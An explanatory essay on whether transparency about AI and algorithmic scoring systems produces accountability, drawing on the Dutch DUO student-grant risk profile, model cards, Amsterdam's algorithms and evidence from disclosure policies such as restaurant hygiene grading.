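# Transparency of AI systems: can disclosure and design deliver accountability?

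## What transparency and accountability mean for an AI system

An AI system is transparent to the extent that people outside the group that controls it can get information about the system, how it was made or its effects. Accountability means that an actor must explain its conduct to a forum, such as a court or a regulator, that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Governments, companies and researchers often treat transparency as a route to accountability. *Transparency in artificial intelligence* (Larsson and Heintz, 2020) cites a count of 84 AI ethics guidelines in which transparency was the most common principle. Whether transparency leads to accountability depends on who receives the information and what they can do with it.

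### A student grant and a risk score

Maureen, a Dutch vocational student in hospitality, lived with her grandmother in Rotterdam and received the higher state grant for students who have left their parents' home. In November 2021 inspectors came to the address unannounced several times, until her grandmother felt pressured to let them in. They found few of Maureen's belongings. She was leaving for an internship in Curaçao in five days, and her suitcases were already at her mother's house. The Education Executive Agency (DUO) concluded that she did not live with her grandmother, cut her grant and reclaimed 3,500 euros without first asking for her side.

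Her account comes from Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* (2024), a briefing on the system that DUO used from 2012 to June 2023 to decide whom to check. A short program gave every recipient of the grant a score between 0 and 180, based on age, type of education and the distance between the student's address and the parents'. Younger students and those who lived near their parents scored higher. The program weighted the two lowest levels of vocational training at 1.2, the two upper levels at 1.1, higher professional education at 1 and university at 0.8. Caseworkers then picked students for house visits, mainly from the three highest of five risk bands. The system used no machine learning; officials had drawn up the criteria themselves, starting with a workshop in 2010. Outside researchers later found no documents that justified the criteria or the weights.

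Maureen would have needed to know why the inspectors came, what they reported and how to object within the six weeks the law allows. DUO told students little of this. Those it visited got a leaflet that referred to an online privacy statement. The government's internal auditor found in 2023 that this statement mentioned neither the profiling nor the right to object to it. From 2022, DUO's letters included a standard paragraph that listed several risk factors but omitted education type. Most of the lawyers Amnesty International spoke to did not learn that a risk profile existed until the press wrote about it.

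A journalist needs a pattern across many cases. One clue came in 2020, when DUO mistakenly showed a student the addresses of almost thirty others who had received the same email, nearly all with surnames that did not sound Dutch. The student's lawyer asked DUO for the risk profile but never got a reply, according to DutchNews' *Student finance body ignored signs of ethnic profiling* (2023). Reporters eventually asked 32 lawyers instead about the students they had represented against DUO, and 367 of those 376 students had a migration background. Because the figures cover only students who found a lawyer, they could raise a strong suspicion that the checks were unequal but could not measure how unequal they were.

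Measuring it was a job for a regulator or an auditor, who would need the scoring rules, the reasons for them and the results for different groups of students. The rules alone would not have been enough, because none of the three criteria mentions origin. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) describes how auditors had to combine DUO's records with aggregated figures on migration background from the national statistics office before they could show that the score put students with a non-European background at a disadvantage. By then DUO had scored more than 350,000 students. The government has apologised and set aside 80 million euros to pay up to 2,000 euros to each student affected, as Cursor's *Compensation for students DUO discriminated against* reports.

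### Accountability needs someone to answer to

Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) gives "accountability" a much narrower meaning than everyday use, where the word can stand for almost any virtue of a well-run institution. In his definition, an actor, either an official or an organisation, is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to a forum. The forum can question the actor about its conduct or the quality of the information it provides, and can then pass judgement. The actor may face formal consequences, such as a fine, or informal ones, such as a ruined career. Parliaments, courts, audit offices, professional bodies, journalists and interest groups can all serve as forums, though they ask for different information and judge by different standards.

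Transparency covers the informing stage of accountability but none of the stages that follow. Bovens treats open government as a prerequisite for accountability, but not as accountability itself, because information can be public without any particular body examining it.

Something close to this happened in the Netherlands. An official memorandum accompanying a 2011 change in the law stated that DUO would use a risk profile, so the profile's existence was on the public record for twelve years. The education ministry also reported to parliament on two pilots. But the evaluation of those pilots covered only how many students the profile had picked out rightly or wrongly, and neither the ministry nor DUO examined whether some groups fared worse than others. Judges did not look into possible discrimination until October 2024. Press coverage in June 2023 ended the practice by prompting the minister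 to stop the system at once. The press could not impose a penalty itself, but Bovens allows for a forum that exposes a failure and leaves others, such as a parliament, to act on it.

Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include the possibility of consequences. Some think that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens includes consequences because otherwise nothing separates being held to account from providing information without obligation. Others use the word so broadly that transparency becomes one of the dimensions of accountability, which makes it partly true by definition that transparency leads to accountability. Under the narrow definition, evidence can settle whether it does. Williams and colleagues make a similar argument about AI in *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems* (2022), where they argue that principles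 such as transparency and explainability cannot be effective unless somebody can be called to account for meeting them.

People who expect criticism may change what they do before anyone criticises them, which counts in favour of disclosure. Bovens mentions the Dutch and British school inspectorates, which put their reports on individual schools online. He saw little evidence that many parents acted on the detailed reports, yet head teachers increasingly felt obliged to account for themselves in public. So a forum that rarely acts may still have some effect, provided the actor believes that it could act.

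In France, the family branch of the welfare system, CNAF, has published the source code of its risk-scoring algorithm while a legal challenge to the system is still pending. CNAF analyses the data of more than 32 million people every month and calculates over 13 million risk scores, according to *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) by the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net. A low income, unemployment and disability benefits all raise a person's score. La Quadrature du Net is one of 25 organisations challenging the system before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. CNAF had earlier refused to release its source code, but changed course with the version it introduced in January 2026 and presents the publication as part of an ethical approach to design. In a statement carried by the trade union federation Solidaires, the claimants welcomed the step but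 said that transparency alone was not enough. They pointed to an internal CNAF study from 2025 which, they say, acknowledged the algorithm's discriminatory effects. CNAF chose to publish the code, but whether the scoring is lawful is for the court to decide.

### Three kinds of opacity

Even the informing stage can fail for different reasons. In 2016 the scholar Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity. *AI and transparency* (Aula and Erkkilä, 2024) uses her scheme to show that different obstacles call for different policies.

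One source of opacity is secrecy. An organisation may keep its rules to itself to protect a trade secret, to stop people from gaming the system, or because nobody requires it to publish them. Disclosure removes this kind of opacity directly. For example, the whole formula for the DUO score would fit on a page, and a student could have checked it with a calculator.

Another barrier is a lack of technical literacy, when information is available but the reader does not have the skills to use it. Publishing source code does little to help most benefit claimants unless someone competent reads it on their behalf. Teaching the public more about AI might help, but *Four Facets of AI Transparency* (Larsson, Haresamudram and colleagues, 2023) warns that this can push the work of scrutiny onto individual users. It also cites research on privacy notices in which people found the amount of information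 overwhelming and ignored it, which suggests that disclosure aimed at the wrong reader can leave that reader no better informed.

The last source of opacity is machine learning. In a machine-learning system, a program rather than a developer produces the decision rule, by adjusting numerical settings, often a very large number, until the outputs fit the training data. Burrell described a mismatch between this mathematical procedure and the way people interpret meaning. Releasing the settings does not remove this mismatch, because experts with full access face it too. They can test how the system behaves, choose a simpler kind of model, or use a second method to approximate how the model reaches its outputs, but each of these takes work beyond publishing files.

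DUO did not know the effects of its own system, a problem that none of Burrell's three kinds of opacity quite covers. In 2017, after a scandal over discriminatory risk scoring in childcare benefits, officials at the education ministry reviewed the student profile. They reasoned that it could not discriminate because its criteria were objective and did not include race, but nobody measured the results. Holstege and colleagues note that such a measurement normally requires data on ethnicity, which privacy law often keeps organisations from holding. An organisation can disclose only what it has found out, so requiring it to publish achieves little here unless it must also investigate its system's effects.

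### One output, the model, and everything around it

An explanation is an account of why a system gave a particular output. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI systems understandable, call this a local explanation. They contrast it with a global explanation, which describes how the model works in general. Information about the system as a whole is broader still and includes its error rates, purpose, makers and the people it affects.

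Explanations of individual decisions and figures for a whole population reveal different things. In a 2024 court case, the Dutch minister gave a good explanation of why DUO had selected one student for a visit: she was young, lived close to her parent and attended one of the lowest levels of vocational training. That explanation does not reveal discrimination, which shows up only in figures for the whole student population. But Maureen could not have learned from those figures why inspectors were at her grandmother's door. The European Union's AI Act provides for both kinds of information. It gives people a right to an explanation of the part a high-risk system played in a decision about them, and it requires such systems to be registered in an EU database. In late 2024, Amnesty International found it unclear whether a set of handwritten rules like DUO's would count as an AI system under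 the Act.

The model is also distinct from the wider system of people, rules and software in which an organisation uses it. At DUO the score only moved students up or down a list. Caseworkers then applied their own criteria, favouring a visit if the student lived with a relative, as Maureen did, and ruling one out if the student lived in student housing. Outside researchers found that this manual step made the disparity worse. Inspectors from private firms carried out the visits and could question the neighbours if nobody was home. Under the 2011 change in the law, DUO no longer had to prove where a student lived and could withdraw the grant if it was merely "plausible" that the student did not live at the registered address. Maureen lost her money in this part of the process, and publishing the scoring formula would have exposed none of it.

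The same goes for claims that a model works. The ministry defended risk profiling as about ten times more effective than random checks, citing detected misuse rates of 38.9% and 35.3% in two years with the profile, against 3.6% and 3.8% in random samples. But those figures count what DUO judged to be misuse under the lowered standard of proof. They also reflect selection by both the program and the caseworkers, so they do not measure how much the score contributed.

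Where an investigator draws the boundary of "the system" affects who has to answer for it. The Dutch data protection authority examined the algorithm and left out the manual selection. The minister argued in court that the profile was only a selection tool and had no influence on the decision to withdraw the grant, but the court disagreed. When a decision passes through many people, outsiders struggle to establish who is responsible for what, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. Larsson and Heintz mention a report on "algorithmic transparency" that lists seven things to examine, only one of which is the algorithm. They side with Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, critics of the transparency ideal, who would rather look across a system, at the people and institutions it connects, than inside it.

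A broad enough view of the system includes the decision to use a score at all. A Dutch state commission concluded that DUO did not sufficiently examine the alternatives, and that the government should stop data-driven profiling and check people at random or check everyone. One of its reasons, according to Cursor's *State Commission*, is that these methods are easier to explain.

### Where the hope in transparency comes from

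Aula and Erkkilä trace the belief in transparency to the Enlightenment idea that citizens can and should scrutinise those who rule them, and to a Swedish law of 1766 that gave people the right to publish government documents. From the 1980s, programmers in the free software movement argued that source code should be public. In the 1990s, anti-corruption campaigners called for openness, and economists saw it as a remedy for markets in which one side knows more than the other. People in these traditions want different things from openness, including democratic control, fair competition and faster innovation, which helps to explain why AI companies and their critics can both call for it. Larsson and Heintz point out that people habitually speak of knowing as seeing, so a "black box" sounds bad and a transparent system sounds good even before anyone has asked who can see inside it.

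There are four positions in the debate over AI transparency. Supporters of disclosure hold that publishing information makes institutions answerable, because outsiders will use it and insiders know they might. Advocates of transparent design think that information released afterwards often explains too little, and want developers to design systems from the start so that people can understand and check them. Critics concerned with power argue that information changes nothing unless the people who receive it can question or sanction those who provide it. Others go further and argue that transparency can itself do harm, for instance by helping people game a system or by making a disputed practice look reformed.

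## Transparency of design, of process and of outcome

People who agree that an AI system should be transparent often want different information about it. In *Moral transparency of and concerning algorithmic tools*, Hayes, van de Poel and Steen (2022) define something as transparent to an audience when that audience can get enough relevant, understandable information about it for their purpose. On this view, the same system can be transparent to an engineer who wants to repair it and opaque to a claimant who wants to appeal. When the purpose is to hold somebody to account, the useful information falls into three broad kinds.

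Design transparency is information on what a system is for and how its makers turned that goal into a measure of success. Process transparency is information on the steps taken to develop, test, deploy and oversee the system, and who took them. Outcome transparency is information on how the system performs in use, including its errors, and whom it affects.

At DUO, design information would have included a reason for giving the lowest levels of vocational training the highest weight. Process information would have shown that nobody had tested the risk profile for discrimination. Outcome information would have shown that the profile disadvantaged students with a non-European background.

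### An invented example: 10,000 benefit claims

In this invented example, a benefits agency receives 10,000 claims, half from group A and half from group B, and 100 claims in each group are fraudulent. A system flags 1,000 claims for investigation, of which 150 are fraudulent and 850 are honest.

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Fraudulent claims | 100 | 100 | 200 |
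| Honest claims | 4,900 | 4,900 | 9,800 |
| Honest claims flagged | 275 | 575 | 850 |
| False positive rate | 5.6% | 11.7% | 8.7% |

Precision, the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent, is 150 out of 1,000, or 15%. The false positive rate, the share of honest claimants whom the system flags, is 275 out of 4,900 in group A and 575 out of 4,900 in group B, so an honest person in group B is about twice as likely to face an investigation. Both groups commit fraud equally often, so more fraud in group B cannot explain the difference.

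A design disclosure would state the agency's goal and how it measures success. The agency might regard the system as fair if it catches the same share of fraud in each group, say 75 cases out of 100. The system would then pass this test even though it flags honest people in group B twice as often as those in group A. A reader of the disclosure could see that the test allows this and object, but could not tell that it had happened.

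A process disclosure might report that the agency cleaned its data, checked for bias, trained its caseworkers and left every final decision to a person. All of that could be true whether or not the two false positive rates were equal. The disclosure would still give a critic some leads, such as whom to ask for the results of the bias check.

What outsiders learn from an outcome disclosure depends on which figures the agency picks. The system classifies 9,100 of the 10,000 claims correctly, so the agency could report 91% accuracy, although a system that flagged nobody would reach 98%. It could also report that the system finds fraud seven and a half times as often as random checks, which would find it in 2% of claims. Neither figure shows the gap between the groups, which appears only if the agency reports errors for each group separately. Even then, outsiders would not learn why the system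 flags group B more often, or whether an investigation means a letter or a stopped payment.

A real agency might not know all of these numbers. It never finds out about the other 50 frauds unless it also checks a random sample of the claims that weren't flagged.

### Design publicity

Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, ask what the public would need to know to debate whether an algorithm's decisions are justified. A rejected loan applicant may learn from an explanation of a single decision which facts to change, but the explanation presupposes that the lender should judge people by those facts. Their alternative, design publicity, has four parts.

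Value transparency means stating the goal, why it is worth pursuing and any moral limits on pursuing it, such as fairness or privacy. Translation transparency means showing how the developers turned the goal into something a computer can calculate. For example, an airline that wants to predict which customers it is losing could count as lost everyone who brought in no revenue for a year, or leave out those who still flew on free promotional tickets, and each choice leads to a different model. Performance transparency covers how well the system meets its goal, including how the developers tested it and on what data. Consistency transparency means proving that the organisation applies the same rule to everyone and announces any change to it.

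Loi and colleagues illustrate this with a stadium whose owners are considering face recognition at the entrance to keep out terrorists. The owners also want the system to be reliable and fair, and not to disrupt the match too much. When translating these goals into a design, the vendor might treat letting in one terrorist as no worse than turning away one innocent fan, and train the system to make as few mistakes as possible. It might define fairness as equal error rates across race and gender groups, and publish those rates. Security experts would probably protest that missing a terrorist is far worse than delaying a fan. Loi and colleagues welcome such protests because they want the vendor to expose its choices to criticism and do not expect it to get them right the first time.

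Consistency matters for individual decisions. Loi and colleagues imagine a hospital that uses software to allocate a scarce life-saving treatment at random, until the person in charge recognises the head physician's son and gives it to him. The hospital is then unfair even though its software is still fair. But consistency does not guarantee fairness, since an employer could consistently reject every applicant from certain addresses. Consistency is also hard to maintain when developers retrain a model often, because the same person could get a different result a month later.

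Even a good system will treat some people wrongly, but Loi and colleagues use the work of the political philosopher John Rawls to argue that its decisions can still be justified. Rawls judged economic institutions by the results they tend to produce. He held that if the institutions are just and officials apply them impartially, each person's resulting share is also just. Loi and colleagues argue by analogy that if an algorithm pursues justifiable goals to a justifiable degree, and an organisation applies it consistently, all of its decisions are justified, including those based on a wrong prediction.

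The philosopher Stefan Buijsman, who examined several approaches to transparency in 2024, links this argument to what Rawls called imperfect procedural justice, in which a procedure aims at a correct answer but cannot guarantee it. Rawls's example was a criminal trial, which supports a weaker conclusion than the one Loi and colleagues draw. When a properly run trial convicts an innocent person, the court may have done nothing wrong, yet the verdict is still a miscarriage of justice and the person has good reason to appeal. In the invented example, the agency might be able to justify using the system, but each of the 850 honest claimants would still be entitled to a quick correction, and none of the four parts of design publicity covers how they could get one.

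### Model cards

A model card is a standard one- or two-page document that states a model's intended use, test results and limits. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* because developers released models with very little information about where they might fail. Each card has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that may affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations.

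The results matter most, and Mitchell and colleagues want them broken down by group and by combinations of groups. They cite a failed lawsuit against General Motors in 1976 to show why combinations matter. The company hired white women as secretaries and Black men for factory work. Because it hired both women and Black people, the judges concluded that it could not have discriminated against Black women.

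One of their two sample cards describes a model that detects smiles in photographs. When the model labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than for other groups. The card also warns that it could not report results by race or skin type, a known source of errors in this kind of software, because the test photographs had no labels for either.

The other card compares two versions of a model that scores how toxic online comments are. The first version did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the later version did much better. The card also includes some design information, such as the definition of "toxic" used by the people who labelled the training data. The training data was proprietary, so the card describes it only in general terms.

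Developers write their own model cards, and Mitchell and colleagues concede that a card is only as reliable as its author. They doubt that anyone can soon standardise the format enough to prevent misleading results, and recommend using cards alongside outside audits.

Cards have since become common on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, but many contain little information. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that 67% of the models there had a card, with a median length of about 238 words. *Cataloguing Hugging Face Models to Software Engineering Activities* (2025) looked at 5,027 models for software engineering and found evaluation results for only 5.55% of them.

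In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found model cards for 498 of the 500 most-downloaded models. But the safety sections often gave only general warnings, such as that the model may produce harmful content, without explaining how anyone had tested this. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) read 100 cards and found that over 90% included performance metrics, while about 60% addressed bias and fairness, often superficially. So developers often neglect the comparison between groups that Mitchell and colleagues cared about most.

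The format also suits single-task models better than general-purpose ones. A tester can count a smile detector's mistakes, but people use a general-purpose model for a huge range of tasks. *EvalCards* (2025) points out that the original template predates general-purpose models and has no dedicated place for safety evaluations.

### What a list of safeguards leaves out

Buijsman classes both model cards and design publicity as outcome-based because both end with figures on how well the finished system performs. Under the definitions used here, however, the value and translation parts of design publicity are design information. The meaning of "process" also varies. PyKale's *Process transparency*, teaching material based on a 2021 framework by Ostmann and Dorobantu, applies the term to everything about a system's design, development and deployment except its internal logic, so test results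 count as process information.

In the UK, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, and the Alan Turing Institute call an explanation of one specific decision "outcome-based". *What goes into an explanation?*, part of the ICO's guidance *Explaining decisions made with AI*, contrasts this with a process-based explanation. The ICO is reviewing the guidance because of a data law passed in June 2025. "Process" can also mean how an authority reaches a decision about a person, for instance whether it hears from them first.

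Buijsman mostly uses "process" for the way developers built a system and introduced it into an organisation. He thinks transparency should let people judge whether a system's use is legitimate, and that information about process in this sense cannot do that. Developers cannot reliably predict a machine-learning system's behaviour from the steps they took to build it, so outsiders who read about those steps cannot either.

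His main example is an algorithm that Amsterdam developed to rank reports of illegal holiday lets. Dutch News' *Amsterdam trials algorithm to track down illegal holiday lets* (2020) appeared soon after a court ruling on SyRI, a government system for detecting welfare fraud. Legal experts said at the time that councils could still use algorithms if they were transparent and limited in their approach. Amsterdam published a good deal about the holiday-let algorithm in an algorithm register, a public list in which government bodies describe their automated systems.

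The entry in the national Algorithm Register, *Enforcing illegal holiday rentals*, explains that the algorithm only affected the order in which staff handled reports, and that inspectors decided whether a rental was illegal. Staff could see which facts had raised or lowered each risk estimate. They received written instructions and a workshop on the risks of algorithms, and somebody had the job of monitoring the system so that staff would not trust it too much.

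Under "Performance", the entry explains that the type of model used can approximate reality closely but may fit the details of past cases too tightly, and that the developers had studied how to avoid this. It does not say how often the model was right. Buijsman, who read the April 2024 version, writes that the same text could describe a system with 60% or 99% accuracy. That version also included a promise to research bias during the pilot with a software toolkit, but did not specify which measure of fairness the city would apply. The choice matters a lot. In a simulation Buijsman cites, a lender gave loans to two groups equally often and still widened the gap between them, because more people in the poorer group received loans they could not repay.

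The city last changed the national entry in September 2025 and now lists the algorithm as out of use. The entry mentions an extensive evaluation during a pilot, but it still gives no accuracy figure or results by group. The impact assessment field is blank, although there is a link to a separate document.

Another Amsterdam project supports Buijsman's point with actual results. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes a model that picked out welfare applications for investigation. The city chose an understandable type of model and tested it on recent applications before using it on anyone. It also compared errors across groups, and the original model looked different depending on the measure:

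| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flagged applicants who were wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harder on Dutch applicants by the last measure and on non-Dutch applicants by the other three. When groups differ in how many applications really need investigating, reducing the gap on one measure tends to widen it on another. The city decided to equalise the share of all applicants wrongly flagged because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. People could reasonably disagree with that design choice.

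The city then reweighted the training data, and most of the gap it was targeting disappeared in tests. In the summer of 2023 it let the model screen all incoming applications. Now Dutch applicants were more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22% more likely than men. The number of investigations mostly went up, but they were hardly any more likely to find something. In November 2023 the city announced that it would shelve the project.

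A process disclosure written just before that pilot would have been accurate and impressive, but readers could not have predicted the result from it. The same is true of an outcome disclosure based on the tests, so a figure from before deployment needs checking against figures from actual use. But the city discovered the problem because its process included a pilot and a comparison between groups. Lighthouse Reports could examine the model because the city handed over its documentation and code and ran analyses on data that privacy law barred it from sharing.

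Buijsman's criticism therefore applies to descriptions of safeguards without results, and is much weaker against process information in Ostmann and Dorobantu's wide sense. Outcome figures are hard to interpret without knowing how they were produced, as with the detection rates the Dutch education ministry cited for the student profile.

### Buijsman's value-based proposal

Buijsman prefers outcome information but thinks model cards and design publicity cover too little of it, because they concentrate on the algorithm and leave out the people who use it. He mentions a pilot of a system for detecting cardiac arrest in emergency calls. The operators ignored it, so its accuracy made no difference. In the invented example, caseworkers might quickly clear most of the honest people flagged in group A but few of those in group B. The model's false positive rates would stay at 5.6% and 11.7%, but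 the real gap between the groups would grow.

He also objects that error rates do not measure how an authority treats people. Research on procedural fairness suggests that people care about having a say and about whether officials take their needs seriously, not only about whether the decision is correct. A benefits agency could have low error rates and still never listen to claimants.

His own proposal starts from the values that people want the whole decision-making process to respect. An organisation would publish:

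1. the values it considers relevant, such as accuracy, fairness, privacy and contestability, meaning that people can challenge a decision and have it corrected;
2. what it takes each value to mean in this case;
3. a requirement for each value that someone can measure and check;
4. how well the system meets these requirements, and whether it continues to do so over time;
5. where the values conflict, and what the organisation chose to do about it.

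For a fraud detection system, fairness might mean that false accusations fall equally on different groups. The agency would measure this both for the algorithm and for the final decisions its staff make. For contestability, it might report how easily people can use the complaints procedure, how many mistakes it has corrected and how much harm the accused suffered in the meantime.

This largely answers the objection that outcome reporting ignores the people around the algorithm, since the agency would have to publish figures on what those people do. But some of these figures would be ambiguous. Few successful complaints could mean that the agency makes few mistakes or, as at DUO, that few people know there is anything to complain about.

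The proposal deals less well with how an authority treats people. Buijsman adds having a say to the list of values, and an agency could partly measure this, for instance by counting how many claimants it heard before stopping their payments. He expects an agency's goodwill to be clear if it considered the right values and explained how it handled conflicts between them. But that is evidence of good intentions, which he rejected as insufficient in the Amsterdam register entry. Here too, an agency would need something closer to an outcome, such as a survey of people it had investigated.

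The organisation also chooses the values and their definitions itself, beyond what the law requires. Buijsman hopes that journalists and auditors will notice when it leaves out something important. If Dutch education officials had followed the five steps when they reviewed the student profile in 2017, they could have defined fairness as leaving race out of the formula, and the profile would have met that requirement. But they would have had to publish the definition, and a critic could have challenged it six years before the press exposed the system.

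## The case that disclosure makes institutions answerable

A published definition of fairness has no effect until somebody objects to it. Supporters of disclosure expect that somebody will, even if most people never read what an organisation publishes. A few competent readers are enough if they can do something the organisation cares about, such as buying from a competitor, writing a news story or opening an investigation.

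Disclosure also demands less of a government than direct regulation does. A regulator that wants to cap a system's error rate has to work out a reasonable cap, whereas one that requires companies to publish their error rates only has to know that errors matter.

Most of the evidence for this view comes from outside AI. In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) studied 15 American and three international policies that require organisations, mainly companies, to publish specific facts about their products or practices. They note that companies usually volunteer good news about themselves, so what the law forces them to disclose is mostly bad news. According to a review in The American Prospect, they counted 133 such policies adopted by the US federal government alone between 1996 and 2005. Fung and colleagues began as sceptics and ended as what they call pragmatists, because some of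 the policies were costly failures and others clearly worked.

### The action cycle

Fung and colleagues describe a successful disclosure policy as a cycle. An organisation releases information, people take it in, some of them choose differently because of it, and the organisation notices and changes what it does. Restaurants in Los Angeles County, for example, display a hygiene grade of A, B or C at the entrance. A diner sees a C and eats elsewhere, and losing that customer gives the owner a reason to clean the kitchen.

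The whole cycle can take place without achieving anything useful. Fung and colleagues say that a policy has effects if it changes people's behaviour, but is effective only if those changes serve its purpose. For example, shoppers who read a label might switch to biscuits with less sugar but more saturated fat, which would not reduce their risk of heart disease.

People use information when it helps with a decision they face, reaches them when and where they make it, and is easy to understand. A hygiene grade is of little use in a town with one restaurant. Large American companies must give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs, but the decision is usually final by then. Employers must provide safety sheets on hazardous chemicals, but in one study workers understood only about 60% of their contents.

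Similar conditions apply to the organisation. It has to care how people respond, be able to tell why they are responding, and have the means to act on it. A restaurant owner can see an empty dining room, while a hospital can hardly tell whether patients went elsewhere because of its published death rates or because of their insurance. But nobody in the cycle has to share the government's goals. Disclosure can still work when the owner only wants money, as long as a cleaner kitchen is the easiest way to make it.

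Fung and colleagues looked closely at eight of the American policies and rated them using other researchers' studies:

| What organisations must disclose | Who mainly acted on it | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Company accounts | Investors, helped by analysts and brokers | Highly effective |
| Restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles | Diners | Highly effective |
| Mortgage lending by race, gender and income | Community groups and bank regulators | Highly effective |
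| Nutrients in packaged food | Some shoppers, especially better-educated ones | Moderately effective |
| Toxic releases from factories | Legislators and regulators | Moderately effective |
| Hazardous chemicals at work | Employers and companies buying chemicals | Moderately effective |
| Death rates in heart surgery | Some hospitals, but few patients | Ineffective, though perhaps moderately effective in New York |
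| Plant closures and mass layoffs | Hardly anyone | Ineffective |

The highly effective policies met the conditions best. But the same three people judged both the conditions and the results, and most studies of the results were already available, so the close fit is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be.

They also found that disclosure policies were more likely to weaken over time than to improve. The ones that grew stronger had powerful groups representing the people who used the information, benefited at least some of the disclosing organisations, and produced content people could understand.

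In AI, the cycle works better where people can choose between providers. A company choosing between two AI products can use published error rates to buy the better one. But a benefit claimant cannot take the claim to a different agency, so the cycle stops unless somebody else acts on the claimant's behalf.

### Readers other than the customer

A US law of 1975, which Congress strengthened in 1989, requires banks to report their home loans by neighbourhood and by the borrower's race, gender and income. Few people consult these reports before applying for a mortgage, but community groups, economists and regulators used them to show that racial discrimination was common. The community groups then negotiated with individual banks.

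They had leverage because federal regulators consider how well a bank serves its local communities before they approve a merger. Banks tended to improve their lending before they applied to merge, and the disclosures helped Black and other minority borrowers get more mortgages during the 1990s. This is strong evidence for the value of intermediaries, people who interpret information for others or act on it for them, but these intermediaries could rely on a regulator with the power to refuse a merger.

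Companies may also react before anyone has used the information, as the head teachers in Bovens's example did. In 1986 Congress required factories to report how much of each listed toxic chemical they released. Most house buyers and local residents made little use of the figures. Yet as soon as the requirement took effect, executives of some major companies announced plans to cut their toxic pollution by as much as 90%. Fung and colleagues attribute this to fear of bad publicity and stricter regulation. The first reports did bring national news coverage and a temporary fall in the share prices of many polluters. They also gave officials who had long wanted tougher rules the figures they had lacked.

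Reported pollution fell substantially over the next decade. Some of that drop came from changes in how companies estimated their releases rather than from actual cuts. Journalists also mistook the weight of a factory's releases for a measure of the danger to health, which encouraged companies to reduce the weight rather than the danger.

Having to report something can make an institution examine it, even if nobody reads the report. Chief executives had to sign their companies' pollution reports, and some said this made them focus on their total pollution for the first time. Similarly, a duty to publish results for each group of students would have forced DUO to calculate them.

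Other businesses can make better use of disclosures than the public can. The safety sheets that confused workers were useful to companies that bought chemicals, and in an early survey 30% of employers had switched to safer chemicals. Model cards might work similarly, since companies that build products on a model have the skills to read its card and a reason to avoid a bad model.

New York's reports on heart surgery raise the possibility that professional pride or embarrassment is enough to make hospitals improve. Death rates, adjusted for how ill the patients were, fell in the first three years, and by 1992 New York had the lowest rate of any state for bypass operations. Patients and insurers did not seem to use the reports, and the better hospitals did not gain market share. Researchers disagree about how much credit the reports deserve, partly because surgeons can improve their figures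 by turning away the sickest patients.

Intermediaries usually need more detail than the public. *Fudging the nudge*, Ho's study of restaurant grading, argues for releasing the full inspection records so that outsiders can examine how well a food safety programme works and explain the findings to consumers. The equivalent for an AI system would be test results that researchers can analyse themselves, alongside a short summary for everyone else.

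### Restaurant grades and the disputed fall in illness

Restaurant grading became the standard example of successful disclosure because it seemed to work at every stage of the cycle. Los Angeles County already graded its restaurants when it introduced grade cards for their windows in 1998. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, reported that inspection scores then rose, customers became more sensitive to hygiene, and hospital admissions for foodborne illnesses fell by about 20% compared with the rest of California. Diners switching to cleaner restaurants did not fully explain the fall in admissions, so the restaurants themselves had presumably improved.

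Some cities in the county made the cards compulsory and others left the choice to restaurants. Revenue rose by 3.3% where posting was compulsory and by 2.6% where it was voluntary, perhaps because diners took a missing card as a bad sign. The Transparency Policy Project, which Fung and colleagues run, reports that the share of restaurants with an A rose from 58% at the start to 83% by 2003. More lenient inspectors could have produced some of the rise. The scheme also relied on about 75,000 inspections in 2003, so it wasn't especially cheap.

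The health finding has not held up well. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, reproduced it from the original five years of data, then added hospital records from as early as 1983 and salmonella case reports from as early as 1964. The longer records showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had struck Southern California before grading began, mostly because of contamination at a single large egg ranch. Cases peaked around 1994 and then fell across the region, but not in Northern California, which had no such outbreak. Comparing Los Angeles with the rest of the state therefore made grading look effective.

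Neighbouring Orange County did not grade its restaurants, but in 1998, the first year of the cards in Los Angeles, its salmonella rate fell from 20.3 to 12.0 cases per 100,000 people, while the rate in Los Angeles fell from 20.0 to 16.1. Ho and colleagues also ran the original analysis as if the rest of Southern California had introduced the cards, and found an equally large apparent benefit.

In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that hospital admissions had fallen in Los Angeles relative to the rest of California. They accepted that the difference was not statistically significant when they compared Los Angeles only with its southern neighbours, and suggested that the benefits of grading might have spread to those counties. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, considered such a spread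 unlikely because inspectors needed months to visit more than 20,000 restaurants, yet the supposed benefit appeared in the first quarter of 1998 and was just as large across ten counties, some far from Los Angeles.

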